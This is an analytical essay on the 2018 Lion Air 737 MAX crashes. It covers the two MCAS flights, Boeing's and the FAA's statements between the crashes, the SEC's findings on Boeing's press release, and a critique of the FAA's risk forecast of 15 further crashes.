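After landing in Jakarta, the captain wrote in the maintenance log that the airspeed and altitude readings had disagreed and that a light for the column-force system had come on. He left out the stick shaker, the runaway stabilizer, the cutout switches and the hour or more of trimming by hand. He told investigators he had thought the stick shaker resulted from the problems he reported. The crew had also returned the cutout switches to their normal position, which removed another clue for the mechanic.

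The captain mentioned the trim in an electronic report to Lion Air's safety department. He wrote that the Speed Trim System, an older automatic function, was "running to the wrong direction", and suspected that the difference in airspeeds was the cause. He had mistaken MCAS for that system. The department acknowledged the report at about 8:30 the next morning, two hours after the crash. He also sent the same text to the duty management pilot, who was in Saudi Arabia and considered it a routine technical problem. Under Indonesian rules, the flight was a serious incident that KNKT had to investigate.

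Overnight, the mechanic in Jakarta flushed the units that measure air pressure for the captain's instruments, cleaned an electrical connector, ran tests that passed and released the aircraft at 2:30 a.m. The mechanic did not do a required leak test. But KNKT found that the procedures for disagreeing airspeeds and altitudes could not have solved the problem anyway, because they called only for a visual inspection of the AOA sensor. The procedure for the AOA DISAGREE alert led to a check of the measured angle, but the alert did not work on this aircraft.

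### Lion Air 610

The captain of the next flight was 31 and had 6,028 flying hours, 5,176 of them on 737s. The first officer was 41 and had 5,174 hours, 4,286 of them on 737s. The captain had the flu and coughed about 15 times in an hour of preparation. The airline had called the first officer at 4 a.m. for a flight that was not on his original schedule. The first officer's training records included repeated remarks about aircraft handling, and instructors had told the captain to improve his teamwork. The two talked about a known defect in a navigation receiver, but the voice recorder captured no discussion of the previous flight's problems.

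The times that follow are in Jakarta time, seven hours ahead of Universal Time.

The captain's stick shaker started at 6:20:35, as the nose wheel lifted. Within seconds of takeoff, the first officer called out that the airspeeds disagreed and asked the captain whether he wanted to return, but the captain did not answer.

At 6:21, the crew received an altitude warning. The first officer asked the controller for the aircraft's altitude and was told 900 feet, but that figure came from the aircraft's own transponder, so it could not show which instrument was right. The captain asked for the memorized first steps of the unreliable-airspeed checklist. The first officer did not respond or carry them out. He told the controller that they had a "flight control problem" and asked for a place to hold.

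At 6:22 the captain asked the first officer to take over, and the first officer told him to stand by. At 6:22:33 the flaps finished retracting and the stabilizer moved nose-down for about 10 seconds, from 6.1 to 3.8 units. The captain called for the flaps to come out again and trimmed nose-up for five seconds. The aircraft lost about 600 feet.

From 6:23 to 6:24, with the flaps out, the automatic trim still moved occasionally, usually for only a second or two, presumably because of Speed Trim rather than MCAS. The first officer spent most of this period trying to find the airspeed checklist. In simulator sessions that December, crews who left the flaps at their takeoff setting had no significant difficulty returning to land. On the real flight, the flaps began to retract again at 6:24:52, and the voice recorder captured no discussion of this.

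The flaps were fully up at 6:25:27, and MCAS activated at once. Over about the next five minutes, the captain countered 21 MCAS commands. He usually interrupted them after three to seven seconds, then held his own switch for about as long or longer. In KNKT's record, the MCAS commands add up to about 96 seconds of nose-down trim, and the crew's add up to about two minutes of nose-up trim. The crew's switches moved the stabilizer more slowly than MCAS did. The captain kept the trim close to 5 or 6 units for most of this time, and the altitude fluctuated around 5,000 feet.

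The captain never told the first officer how much he was trimming. The first officer had found the checklist and was reading it aloud, but it could not help much. One step required the aircraft to be in trim and stable before the pilots compared their airspeeds, which was impossible with MCAS active. Under the checklist, an airspeed was unreliable if it differed by more than 20 knots from the value in a table, while the two pilots' readings differed by only about 15. The first officer also had to handle the radio. The controller gave eight heading instructions after learning of the problem, and he did not give the crew priority because they had not declared an emergency. At 6:28 the captain sent for a Lion Air mechanic who was traveling as a passenger and was not qualified on the MAX.

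At 6:30:48, the captain asked the first officer to take control and did not mention the trim. The first officer trimmed nose-up for three seconds, bringing the trim to 5.4 units, and said he had control. MCAS then activated five more times.

| MCAS began | Nose-down trim from MCAS | First officer's response | Recorded trim (units) | Pull on his column (pounds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6:31:00 | 8 seconds | 1 second | 3.5 | not given |
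| 6:31:15 | 3 seconds | 1 second, then 4 | 3.4 | 65 |
| 6:31:27 | 8 seconds | 2 seconds | 1.3 | 82 |
| 6:31:43 | 4 seconds | 2 seconds | 0.3 before his response | 93 |
| 6:31:53 | until the recording ended | none | near zero | not given |

The first officer was pulling hard throughout, but he trimmed for a total of only 10 seconds in response to the first four commands, which lasted 23 seconds in all. Over the radio, the captain gave the wrong flight number, told the controller that he could not determine the aircraft's altitude and asked for other traffic to stay 3,000 feet above and below. At 6:31:33 the first officer said that the aircraft was flying down. He said it again three seconds later, and the captain answered, "it's ok." By 6:31:46 the aircraft was descending at more than 10,000 feet a minute. Neither pilot had used the cutout switches when the flight data recording ended eight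 seconds later.

### What the evidence suggested

On the day of the crash, Indonesia's transport ministry ordered emergency inspections of every 737 MAX 8 in the country and began a special audit of Lion Air. On 31 October the ministry declared the other MAX jets airworthy, and the minister suspended Lion Air's technical director and some of the technicians who had cleared the crashed aircraft to fly. These decisions focused on maintenance rather than design. The next day searchers recovered the flight data recorder. It held data from 19 flights, so investigators could compare the accident with the flight the night before, and both showed the same 21-degree error and the same nose-down commands. KNKT published a preliminary report in November, which Boeing used to support its account. Searchers did not recover the cockpit voice recorder until 14 January 2019, so for two and a half months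 investigators had a record of the pilots' control movements but no recording of their conversation to help show what they had understood.

The surviving flight was the most ambiguous piece of evidence about whether pilots could cope with an MCAS failure. Its crew had never heard of MCAS, but they stopped it with an existing checklist and landed safely. They also had help, because their captain knew that the AOA sensor was new and a third pilot noticed the dive. MCAS went wrong again on a takeoff about nine hours later, and that flight crashed. Two flights are too few to estimate how many crews would have managed, but they gave no good reason to expect that nearly all of them would.

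KNKT eventually listed nine contributing factors, covering the design, the maintenance and the crews. The table shows why each explanation had some support, though some of the facts in it emerged only as the investigation went on.

| Fact | Reading it supported |
|---|---|
| Mechanics fitted a repaired sensor on 28 October, and it read 21 degrees too high on the next two flights. | Maintenance |
| The mechanic kept no readings from the installation test and supplied photographs that did not match the aircraft. | Maintenance |
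| The captain on 28 October left the stick shaker and the cutout switches out of the maintenance log. | Pilots, for incomplete reporting; maintenance, because the aircraft flew again with the same fault |
| The crew on 28 October stopped MCAS with the cutout switches and reached Jakarta. | Pilots, as proof that a crew could cope; software, because the next flight made it the first of two failures of the same design within a day |
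| The captain of Lion Air 610 countered MCAS 21 times after the final flap retraction, but neither pilot used the cutout switches. | Pilots, because they missed the checklist; software, because MCAS kept activating |
| After the handover, the first officer's trim inputs were much too short. | Pilots |
| One bad sensor was enough to trigger at least 26 nose-down commands. | Software |
| The manuals and training for the MAX did not mention MCAS. | Software, together with Boeing's decisions about what to tell pilots |
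| The AOA DISAGREE alert did not work on this aircraft. | Software; it also weakened the case against the mechanic in Jakarta |

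## What Boeing and the FAA said after the first crash

Between the two crashes, neither Boeing nor the FAA denied that software had pushed the nose of Lion Air 610 down. From the first week of November 2018, they warned pilots that a false AOA reading could make the aircraft repeatedly trim itself nose-down. They said pilots could manage this with an existing checklist. This was true in that the cutout switches do stop MCAS, and the crew that flew the aircraft on 28 October had used them. But it also raised the question of why the crew of Lion Air 610 had not. By the end of November, Boeing was raising that question publicly without naming the software.

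Before the second crash, Boeing and the FAA blamed the pilots mostly indirectly, through what they included in their statements and what they left out. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's conclusion that both organizations were "quick to blame the pilots" is too simple for this period, because the news articles its staff cite date from April 2019 or later, when Boeing and the FAA criticized the crews openly.

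### The bulletin of 6 November

Eight days after the crash, Boeing sent MAX operators a bulletin for the flight crew operations manual about uncommanded nose-down trim caused by erroneous angle of attack (AOA) data. Boeing cited KNKT's early finding that Lion Air 610 had received false AOA data, and said it was writing to emphasize the runaway stabilizer checklist.

Boeing accurately described how MCAS behaved but did not name it. The description included the 10-second movements, the restart five seconds after the pilot released the trim switches, and the need to use both cutout switches to end the cycle. Boeing attributed the movement to "the pitch trim system", a phrase that could also have meant Speed Trim, which pilots already knew. Pilots who read the description carefully could learn what the aircraft might do, but not that the cause would be a function they had never heard of.

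Boeing also listed nine signs of a false angle-of-attack (AOA) reading, among them a stick shaker on one side, a heavier control column, disagreeing airspeeds and an autopilot that would not engage. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure criticizes Boeing for not warning crews that several alarms could go off at once and overwhelm them, which pilots call the startle effect. The committee's staff quote Chesley Sullenberger, the captain who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009, as telling Congress that the effect "is real and it is huge". They also cite a 2016 University of North Dakota dissertation for its conclusion that pilots need 30 to 60 seconds to recover their full mental abilities after a startling event.

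The complaint is slightly unfair, because Boeing did write that "some or all" of the signs could appear. But if the dissertation is roughly right, the timing was a serious problem. Thirty seconds is long enough for two full MCAS activations with a five-second pause between them, and in the simulator test described earlier, two uncountered activations made the column too heavy to move. Boeing's list also didn't indicate which of the nine signs a crew should deal with first.

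Boeing qualified one item on the list, writing that the AOA DISAGREE alert would appear "if the AOA indicator option is installed". This was how it told its customers that an alert they believed to be standard did not work on most of their aircraft.

Boeing's press statement was calmer still. In the statement, reproduced in World Airline News' *Boeing statement on MAX 8 Operations Manual Bulletin* (2018), Boeing said that it issues bulletins whenever appropriate, "as part of its usual processes", and that this one directed operators to existing procedures. Someone who read only the statement would have thought that a sensor was faulty and that Boeing was reminding pilots of those procedures.

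### The directive of 7 November

The FAA made Boeing's instruction binding the next day. Its emergency airworthiness directive required operators to revise the flight manual's chapters on limitations and operating procedures, according to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019). Crews had to carry out the runaway stabilizer checklist if the stabilizer moved without a command and they saw at least one of nine signs, nearly the same as those Boeing had listed.

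The FAA described the danger more bluntly than Boeing did. It wrote that one erroneously high AOA reading could produce repeated nose-down commands, and that the crew might then struggle to control the aircraft, lose significant altitude and possibly hit the ground. An engineer could see both of the design's weaknesses in that passage, its reliance on a single sensor and its repeated commands. The FAA attributed the finding to Boeing's own analysis, so within nine days of the crash Boeing had worked out how the fault could destroy an aircraft. The directive did not mention Lion Air or MCAS.

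An earlier draft mentioned MCAS once. The New York Times reported in July 2019 that an FAA manager had told the agency's engineers to remove the mention at the last minute. Stephen Dickson, by then the head of the FAA, confirmed the deletion in written answers to Congress after a hearing that December and gave two reasons for it.

The first was that MCAS's role in the accident was still unclear. This is hard to accept, because Dickson wrote elsewhere in the same answers that when the FAA issued the directive, it had already determined that the permanent fix was to change MCAS's design. An agency is unlikely to decide to redesign a system if it seriously doubts that the system was involved.

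His second reason was better. None of the documents pilots had contained the name MCAS, and the FAA thought that introducing it might confuse a crew in an emergency. It wanted pilots to recognize a runaway stabilizer and respond, not troubleshoot MCAS. Pilots memorize the first steps of some checklists because they may not have time to diagnose the cause in an emergency, and the cutout switches work whatever is moving the stabilizer. But pilots read a directive on the ground, where they have time to learn a new name. The name was missing from their manuals only because Boeing had asked to leave it out and the FAA had agreed.

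Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, testified at the same hearing for the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, whose members study how people work with machines. In written answers, she called the directive "clearly insufficient" for preventing the second accident. She wrote that the FAA had not explained how MCAS used the sensor to control pitch, so pilots had no adequate mental model of how the system worked or failed. The directive's list of signs was long and did not single out an MCAS failure. Such a failure would also look and feel different to the crew from an ordinary runaway stabilizer, the problem the checklist was written for, and she said this would slow their diagnosis. She thought it even more important that the FAA had not required any training.

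Dickson's reasoning concerns what a crew should do once it has recognized a runaway, while Endsley's concerns how the crew comes to recognize it. The Lion Air flight of 28 October gives Dickson some support, because the captain mistook MCAS for Speed Trim and still used the right switches, which suggests that the correct name was not essential. The flight of 29 October supports Endsley, because another captain countered MCAS more than 20 times and apparently never recognized a runaway. Endsley has the stronger case, since the FAA could not know which kind of crew would come next. A fuller explanation might have helped a crew like the second, and it is difficult to see how it would have harmed one like the first. She did have the advantage of writing after the Ethiopian crash.

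Peter DeFazio, the Democratic chairman of the House committee, complained that the FAA had claimed to tell pilots how to respond to a false activation of MCAS "while actually never mentioning the system by name", AIN reported.

### The message of 10 November

Three days later, Boeing named MCAS in a message to all operators of the 737 NG and the MAX, explaining that many of them had requested the same information. The message had a neutral subject line, "Information – Multi-Modal Stall Warning and Pitch Augmentation Operation". In it, Boeing described what activates MCAS, how fast and how far it moves the stabilizer, and the fact that it can activate repeatedly. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, this was the first time the great majority of MAX crews and airlines had heard of the system.

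This time Boeing left out the crash. The table includes the public statement of 27 November, which comes up again below.

| Document | Mentions Lion Air 610 | Names MCAS | Describes repeated nose-down trim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing's bulletin, 6 November | Yes | No | Yes |
| FAA directive, 7 November | No | No | Yes |
| Boeing's message to operators, 10 November | No | Yes | Yes |
| Boeing's public statement, 27 November | Yes | No | Yes |

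None of the four documents connects MCAS by name with the crash. Boeing had some reason for caution, since by international convention the investigating country, not the manufacturer, speaks for an accident inquiry. That could explain why Boeing did not mention Lion Air in a technical message, but not why it discussed the accident and the behavior of the trim in the bulletin and left out only the name of the system responsible.

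On 12 November the Seattle Times reported that US pilots had not been told about an automatic system linked to the crash. The next day the Wall Street Journal reported that Boeing had withheld information about the system.

### What Boeing concluded internally

The best evidence of what Boeing's leaders believed that November comes from an order that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, issued against the company almost four years later. *Boeing settles SEC antifraud charges* (2022), a post on the law firm Cooley's PubCo blog, summarizes the order in detail.

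Boeing's Safety Review Board, an internal panel, met that month to consider repeated false activations of MCAS. It found that these activations put a high workload on the crew, who might have limited time to act before the aircraft became unrecoverable. The board concluded that this was an "airplane safety issue" and that Boeing had to remedy it. In mid-November Boeing's engineers decided that MCAS needed a redesign and that the fleet could keep flying in the meantime, with the runaway stabilizer checklist as the safeguard. The FAA reached similar conclusions but wanted the redesign much sooner.

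Internally, Boeing therefore held that the procedure was adequate for now but that the design had to change, because the procedure required pilots to do a lot in very little time. Muilenburg and other senior executives learned of the board's conclusions in mid-November. In public, Boeing presented the procedure as adequate without saying that the design had to change.

### The meeting in Fort Worth

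On 27 November Boeing officials met leaders of the Allied Pilots Association, which represents American Airlines' 15,000 pilots, at its headquarters in Fort Worth, Texas. American had 24 MAX jets in service when Lion Air 610 crashed. A recording of the meeting later reached reporters and Congress, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure quotes from a draft transcript.

One Boeing official described MCAS as "just a little bit of software in the flight control system" that changed how the aircraft handled at high angles of attack. The amount of code was irrelevant, because MCAS could move the stabilizer by 2.5 degrees. He also called it a control law, a rule by which a computer turns sensor readings into movements of the controls. The committee's staff answer that this is technically accurate but misleading, because control laws also fly spacecraft and steer underwater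 vehicles. Their stronger objection is that the pilots had not asked to know about every control law on the aircraft, only the one that could take control of the nose from them.

The pilots had read that the failure of one part could cause MCAS to fail. The Boeing official disagreed, saying that "the function and trained pilot" were both part of the system, so the pilot was the backup. "Rightly or wrongly," he added, that was the design criterion and the basis of certification. He was candid and described the hazard rating correctly, but he was also telling the pilots that they had been the safeguard against a system Boeing had not told them about. One union official replied, speaking of the Lion Air crew, "These guys didn't even know the damn system was on the airplane". Daniel Carey, then the union's president, later told Congress that all the redundancy in MCAS had depended on the captain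 and first officer.

Boeing disclosed that it was working on changes, including one that would make MCAS activate only once instead of repeatedly. The official guessed that the work would take "maybe six weeks-ish", but the redesign was still unfinished when the second MAX crashed 15 weeks later. According to AFP's *FAA grilled again over Boeing 737 MAX crisis*, the pilots pressed for safety changes that could have temporarily grounded the aircraft.

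The officials did not mention the test pilot's slow reaction in the 2012 simulator session. The committee's staff acknowledge that these officials may not have known about it. Teal, the program's former chief project engineer, told the staff that he first learned of the result while preparing for his interview in May 2020. If that is right, the people Boeing sent to explain its assumption about pilots could have been unaware that the company had evidence against it.

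The meeting was heated, but Carey thanked the visitors for being "candid and forthright". One Boeing official had said that the worst thing that could happen was a tragedy like Lion Air's, and that another would be even worse.

### The public statement of 27 November

Boeing published its response to KNKT's preliminary report the same day. Some accounts date the response 28 November because it was already that date in Jakarta. World Airline News' *Boeing statement on Lion Air flight 610 preliminary report* (2018) contains the full text.

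After offering condolences, Boeing said the MAX was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies." It then summarized KNKT's report in five paragraphs: two about maintenance, two about the crew that landed safely, and one about the flight that crashed.

In the maintenance paragraphs, Boeing said that airspeed and altitude problems had recurred on each of the four flights before the accident, despite repeated work by mechanics. It noted that Lion Air had replaced an AOA sensor, and that KNKT's report contained no records of how the replacement was installed or calibrated and did not establish whether it was new or refurbished. Boeing dated the sensor change to 27 October, a day earlier than KNKT's final report did. These leads proved sound, but Boeing did not explain why a wrong reading from a single sensor could move the stabilizer.

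In the next two paragraphs, Boeing presented the flight of 28 October as a success for the checklist. The crew experienced "automatic nose down trim", switched off the stabilizer trim within minutes and continued with manual trim. Boeing called the checklist the appropriate procedure for unintended stabilizer movement "regardless of source", which made the source seem unimportant. It described the rest of the flight as uneventful and attributed this to KNKT, but the captain's stick shaker had run until landing. Boeing also pointed out that KNKT did not report the captain telling maintenance about the checklist. This was a fair criticism of the captain, and KNKT later made it too.

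The last of the five paragraphs compares the two crews. Boeing wrote that the Lion Air 610 pilots repeatedly trimmed nose-up and kept control for about ten minutes. It added that, "unlike as is stated with respect to the prior flight," KNKT's report did not state whether they had carried out the runaway stabilizer procedure or used the cutout switches. Boeing never wrote that the pilots had caused the crash, but it implied they were at fault by pointing out this gap right after describing a crew that used the switches and landed.

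The Associated Press (2018) reported on 28 November that Boeing had noted "actions by the flight crew that led to the crash", along with Lion Air's failure to fix repeated problems. Boeing's text did not go that far, but this was a natural way to read it.

Some coverage of KNKT's report itself was different. On the same day, AIN's *Report on Lion Air Flight 610 Raises More Questions* (2018) described the pilots struggling against commands from MCAS, which began two minutes after takeoff and recurred until the crash. FlightGlobal's *Boeing posts detailed response to JT610 preliminary* relied on Boeing's earlier remarks to explain that the checklist would disengage MCAS, because Boeing's new statement didn't mention the system. Two days later, *Boeing 737 MAX Is Safe to Fly, Company Reassures Pilots and Customers* (Meyer, 2018) referred to a recent update of the aircraft's automated safety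 system. MCAS had been on the MAX from the start, so even the business press was still unsure what it was a month after the crash.

### How Boeing edited the statement

The omission of MCAS was at least partly deliberate. According to Cooley PubCo's account of the SEC order, Boeing's communications staff began drafting the statement in mid-November, and some early versions mentioned work with the FAA to "expedite the development and certification of a flight control software update". By 20 November, Boeing's share price had fallen by more than 11 percent amid reports that the company had withheld information about MCAS. Muilenburg complained in an email that Boeing was spending too much time on defense and needed "to start playing some offense".

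He then read a draft of KNKT's preliminary report. He directed his staff to work some of its facts into the press release and suggested removing the passage about the software redesign. The final version mentioned neither the redesign nor the safety board's finding. Boeing's shares rose 4.8 percent after the release came out.

Boeing had shown drafts of the press release to the FAA and the NTSB. A senior NTSB official complained only after publication, calling the release "not appropriate" because Boeing had left out some facts and stressed others to lead readers to its own conclusion. The complaint carries weight because the NTSB was taking part in the investigation and had no commercial interest in the aircraft.

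The SEC (2022) similarly found that Boeing had selectively highlighted facts that suggested pilot error and poor maintenance, and had assured the public that the aircraft was safe while knowing that MCAS posed an ongoing safety issue. According to the SEC order, Boeing had already begun work on the redesign when it published the statement.

The SEC also found that statements made in April 2019, after the Ethiopian crash, were misleading. That month Muilenburg told analysts that there had been "no surprise or gap" in the certification of the MAX. An internal review that Boeing began in late November 2018 had judged the certification compliant, but it had also found that paperwork was missing, including any record of why Boeing removed MCAS from the manuals. Boeing's lawyers had also told Muilenburg about a chat in which an employee admitted having unknowingly misled regulators.

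Boeing agreed to pay $200 million and Muilenburg $1 million, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The SEC charged both with negligence under two provisions of the Securities Act that do not require an intent to deceive. The Act protects investors, and the SEC planned to set up a fund for those harmed by the statements. The order therefore does not decide what Boeing owed to passengers or pilots, and no court tested the order's account. It is still strong evidence on the dates because it draws on Boeing's emails and drafts.

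Boeing could reasonably argue that its engineers and the FAA believed the fleet could fly safely with the checklist. Airliners often fly for months under directives until a permanent repair is ready. This would have justified saying the MAX was safe to fly while Boeing changed the software, but not that it was as safe as any airplane that had ever flown. The early drafts show that Boeing's staff had been ready to write something more accurate.

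### From December to the "one-off" briefing

Boeing told the FAA far more than it told the public. In the December presentation defending its judgment about repeated activations, it acknowledged that engineers had identified false data from a single AOA sensor as a possible failure but, using engineering judgment, had left it out of their formal analysis. They had completed that analysis before the 2016 redesign and had not repeated it. The hazard table still listed the limits of the earlier, weaker MCAS. Boeing maintained that none of this broke any rules.

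The FAA's own review, in a draft report dated 8 February 2019, also found Boeing compliant. The Transportation Department's inspector general later established that this was the FAA's first detailed analysis of MCAS, nearly two years after it had certified the aircraft. The FAA never finished the report because it considered the work superseded once the second MAX crashed. On 30 January, Boeing had proposed only Level A training on MCAS for pilots.

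At a briefing that same February, the FAA called the Lion Air crash a "one-off". Only one aircraft was flying with that miscalibrated sensor, but AOA sensors can fail in other ways, and every MAX would have responded in the same way to a high reading on the active side. Calling the crash a one-off therefore made sense only if the next crew could be relied on to use the checklist. The FAA's own directive had said that this response to a high reading could end in a crash, and by December its staff had projected 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed MCAS.

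Ali Bahrami, the FAA's top safety official, continued to defend that assumption after the second crash. In July 2019 he told a Senate subcommittee that, based on the information the agency had received about Lion Air, "pilot action played a significant role", as KPAX's *FAA defends decisions after first Boeing 737 MAX crash* (2019) reported. In December he told the House committee's staff that the redesign of MCAS was the fundamental issue and had started right after the first accident. When they asked whether the reliance on one sensor, the redesign without a new risk assessment and the inoperative AOA DISAGREE alert had struck him as serious warning signs, he said they had not, because the flight deck was designed on the basis that pilots would step in.

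## The risk calculation that kept the aircraft flying

In the weeks after the Lion Air crash, FAA engineers estimated that just over 15 more MAX jets would crash if Boeing never changed MCAS. They also concluded that the fleet could keep flying until Boeing had new software ready, which the agency expected by July 2019. The forecast and the decision are compatible only if crews would nearly always stop MCAS in time. The FAA assumed that 1 crew in 100 would fail to do so.

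The FAA and Boeing kept the analysis to themselves for a year. The House committee released it at its hearing on 11 December 2019, and PBS's *FAA analysis predicted many more Boeing Max 737 crashes without a fix* (2019) reported the forecast the same day.

### What the FAA calculated

The FAA's Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) is a way of estimating how many accidents a known defect will cause in aircraft already in service. For MCAS, the core of the estimate is a product of three terms:

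expected crashes = exposure × rate of sensor failure × chance that the crew fails

Exposure is the amount of flying the fleet will do. The rate of sensor failure is how often an angle-of-attack sensor sends MCAS a false high reading per unit of flying. The last term is the share of crews who would then lose the aircraft. Because the terms are multiplied, an error in any one of them changes the result by the same factor. If ten times as many crews fail as the FAA assumed, there are ten times as many crashes.

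The FAA's worksheet is part of a nine-page form that the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) reprinted in its hearing record. The form, titled "Maneuver Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) response to Angle of Attack (AOA) failed high", was for the Corrective Action Review Board, a panel of specialists at the FAA's certification office in Seattle. The committee's 2020 report gives most of the inputs, and Marco Eagle's *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) gives the predicted number of crashes to one decimal place. Gizmodo quotes the worksheet's line for deaths as "total uncorrected fatalities: 2920.9", where "uncorrected" means that Boeing never fixes MCAS.

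| Quantity | Figure |
|---|---|
| Eventual size of the MAX fleet | 4,800 aircraft |
| Lifetime of the fleet | 30 years |
| Crews who fail to stop MCAS | 1 in 100 |
| Deaths on the ground | 5 for every 100 on board |
| Fatal crashes without a fix | 15.4 |
| Deaths without a fix | 2,920.9 |

Dividing the deaths by the crashes gives about 190 deaths per crash, about 181 of them on board and 9 on the ground. The FAA assumed that everyone on board would die.

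Accounts differ on the lifetime of the fleet. The House committee uses 30 years, or a fatal crash every two years, while the Marco Eagle uses about 45 years, or one every three. The committee dates the calculation to 3 December 2018, but other accounts date it to November. The FAA later told Congress that its staff had first presented the analysis to the review board on 28 November, so an earlier version probably existed by then.

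The FAA's forecast of 15 crashes already accounted for the emergency airworthiness directive of 7 November, which ordered every operator to use the runaway stabilizer checklist. The FAA therefore couldn't count on the directive to reduce the number further.

Working backward from the result gives a rough idea of the sensor failure rate. If 1 crew in 100 fails, 15.4 crashes require 1,540 false activations. If we assume for simplicity that all 4,800 aircraft fly for the full 30 years, they accumulate 144,000 aircraft-years, with a false activation about once every 94 aircraft-years.

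This rate fits the MAX's early record reasonably well. If the fleet grew steadily from nothing in May 2017 to about 240 aircraft at the time of the Lion Air crash, it had flown about 170 aircraft-years, enough to expect one or two sensor failures of this kind. There was one known case, on the Lion Air jet. The agreement means less if the FAA's engineers used that failure to set their rate. Still, nothing in the early record suggests that they badly underestimated how often sensors would fail, whereas their estimate of how crews would respond was much less reliable.

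### Why the forecast did not lead to a grounding

The forecast of 15 crashes assumed that nobody would change MCAS, but the FAA had decided on a redesign before it finished the analysis. The lifetime total supported requiring the redesign, and whether the fleet could fly in the meantime depended on the much smaller risk over the next few months. Critics often overlooked this distinction and treated the 15 crashes as a toll that the FAA had decided to accept. DeFazio, the committee's chairman, said the agency had "rolled the dice" on the traveling public's safety despite its own calculations.

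The review board's form records that "fleet risk is sufficiently low to allow continued operations" until operators had installed the changes. It also records that the 737-7, a smaller MAX that the FAA had not yet certified, would have an equivalent change from the start.

A rough calculation shows how the FAA could have reached that view. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reports that Boeing delivered nearly 150 MAX jets between the two crashes, bringing the fleet to 387. So about 240 were in service at the start of November 2018, and Boeing was delivering a little over 30 a month. At 30 a month, the fleet would average about 375 aircraft over the nine months to the end of July 2019, or about 281 aircraft-years. This is only 0.2 percent of the 144,000 aircraft-years used in the lifetime forecast.

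The table applies the FAA's implied sensor failure rate to those nine months and varies only the share of crews who fail. The middle column is the expected number of crashes, and the last column is the chance of at least one, assuming crashes are independent.

| Crews who fail | Expected crashes, November 2018 to July 2019 | Chance of at least one crash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.03 | 3 percent |
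| 1 in 10 | 0.30 | 26 percent |
| 1 in 2 | 1.50 | 78 percent |

These figures are illustrative and do not come from the FAA. Assuming a 45-year lifetime lowers the sensor failure rate implied by the 15.4 crashes, and every number in the middle column, by a third, but the pattern stays the same. If 1 crew in 100 fails, a regulator can argue that a 3 percent risk of another crash is tolerable for the few months the manufacturer needs to write and test new software, especially since rushing flight-control software is also dangerous. If 1 in 10 fails, the chance of another crash before the fix is about one in four, and it is hard to imagine a regulator defending that to passengers. If 1 in 2 fails, another crash before the fix is more likely than not.

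Even a 3 percent chance of losing a full airliner is high by the standards of commercial aviation. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) records that DeFazio said at the hearing that the forecast fell short of the FAA's criterion of "10 to the minus 9". That is one catastrophic failure in a billion flying hours, the level engineers normally aim for when they certify a design. His point holds up, since if each MAX made five two-hour flights a day, the FAA's forecast comes to about 29 fatal crashes per billion hours, roughly 30 times the criterion. The FAA could reply that the criterion is for approving new designs. Regulators routinely let aircraft with a known defect fly for a limited time at a higher risk, because otherwise they would have to ground a fleet for every serious fault.

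The reply depends on a short time and a small fleet, and neither condition held very well. A Boeing official in Fort Worth had guessed six weeks, which would have ended the exposure in early January 2019. Waiting until the end of July meant more than five times as much flying with the old software.

Deliveries also kept adding to the exposure. By the second crash, 59 airlines were flying the MAX. If Boeing had stopped deliveries in November, leaving 240 aircraft in service, the fleet would have flown about a third less before the expected fix. Boeing and the FAA could have chosen this option instead of either grounding the fleet or continuing as normal. Boeing would have had to store finished aircraft and wait for payment, but airlines could have kept flying the jets they already had.

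### One loss in two exposures

The FAA had very little direct evidence about how airline crews coped with a false MCAS activation. Two crews were known to have faced one in service, both on the Lion Air jet. One landed and the other crashed. One crash in two cases should have made a failure rate of 1 in 100 harder to believe, though it doesn't mean that half of all crews would fail.

How much harder depends on how confident the FAA had reason to be in its figure beforehand. Statisticians often describe such beliefs with a beta distribution, written Beta(*a*, *b*), which treats the belief as if it came from watching *a* crews fail and *b* succeed. The expected failure rate is then *a* / (*a* + *b*). After seeing one crew fail and one succeed, you add one to each number, and the expected rate becomes (*a* + 1) / (*a* + *b* + 2).

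The following table illustrates this method. The FAA is not known to have done any such calculation. The last column applies the updated rate to the nine months before the expected fix.

| Belief before Lion Air | Expected failure rate before | Expected failure rate after | Expected crashes by end of July 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 99): 1 in 100, held firmly | 1 percent | 2.0 percent | 0.06 |
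| Beta(0.1, 9.9): 1 in 100, held loosely | 1 percent | 9.2 percent | 0.28 |
| Beta(1, 1): every rate equally likely | 50 percent | 50 percent | 1.50 |

Someone who starts from Beta(1, 99) treats the 1 in 100 failure rate as if it came from watching 100 crews, so one loss in two more crews raises the expected rate only to about 2 percent. Beta(0.1, 9.9) has the same initial average but carries the weight of only ten crews, so the expected rate rises about ninefold. The uniform belief, Beta(1, 1), stays at 50 percent because its average already matches one loss in two, although very low and very high rates become less likely. That starting belief is too pessimistic, since pilots trained for a runaway stabilizer and the cutout switches stop MCAS.

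Whether the belief is firm or loose therefore matters a great deal, and the FAA had little to justify a firm one. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure learned of the 1 in 100 figure from an FAA briefing and mentions no experiment supporting it. The committee calls the figure a gross overestimate of pilots' performance, citing the Boeing test pilot who reacted too slowly in a 2012 simulator session. Data on ordinary runaway stabilizers could support some confidence in the figure, but an MCAS failure was harder to recognize.

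A comparison that requires no prior belief also favors a failure rate higher than the FAA's 1 in 100. If 1 crew in 100 fails, the chance of exactly one loss in two exposures is 2 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 2 percent. The chance rises to 18 percent if 1 in 10 fails, and to 50 percent if 1 in 2 fails. The outcome of the two Lion Air flights was therefore about nine times as likely under a failure rate of 1 in 10 as under the FAA's figure, and about 25 times as likely under 1 in 2.

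One loss in two exposures could overstate or understate the risk. Investigators looked at the MAX because one had crashed, so their sample was bound to include at least one failure, and it would miss any false activations that other crews had handled quietly. Such cases are quite possible, since the captain on 28 October left the runaway stabilizer out of the maintenance log, and his flight might never have drawn attention if the next one had landed safely. However, his crew had a third pilot in the cockpit who noticed the dive, and few crews would have one. Without that flight, the record would be one loss in one exposure.

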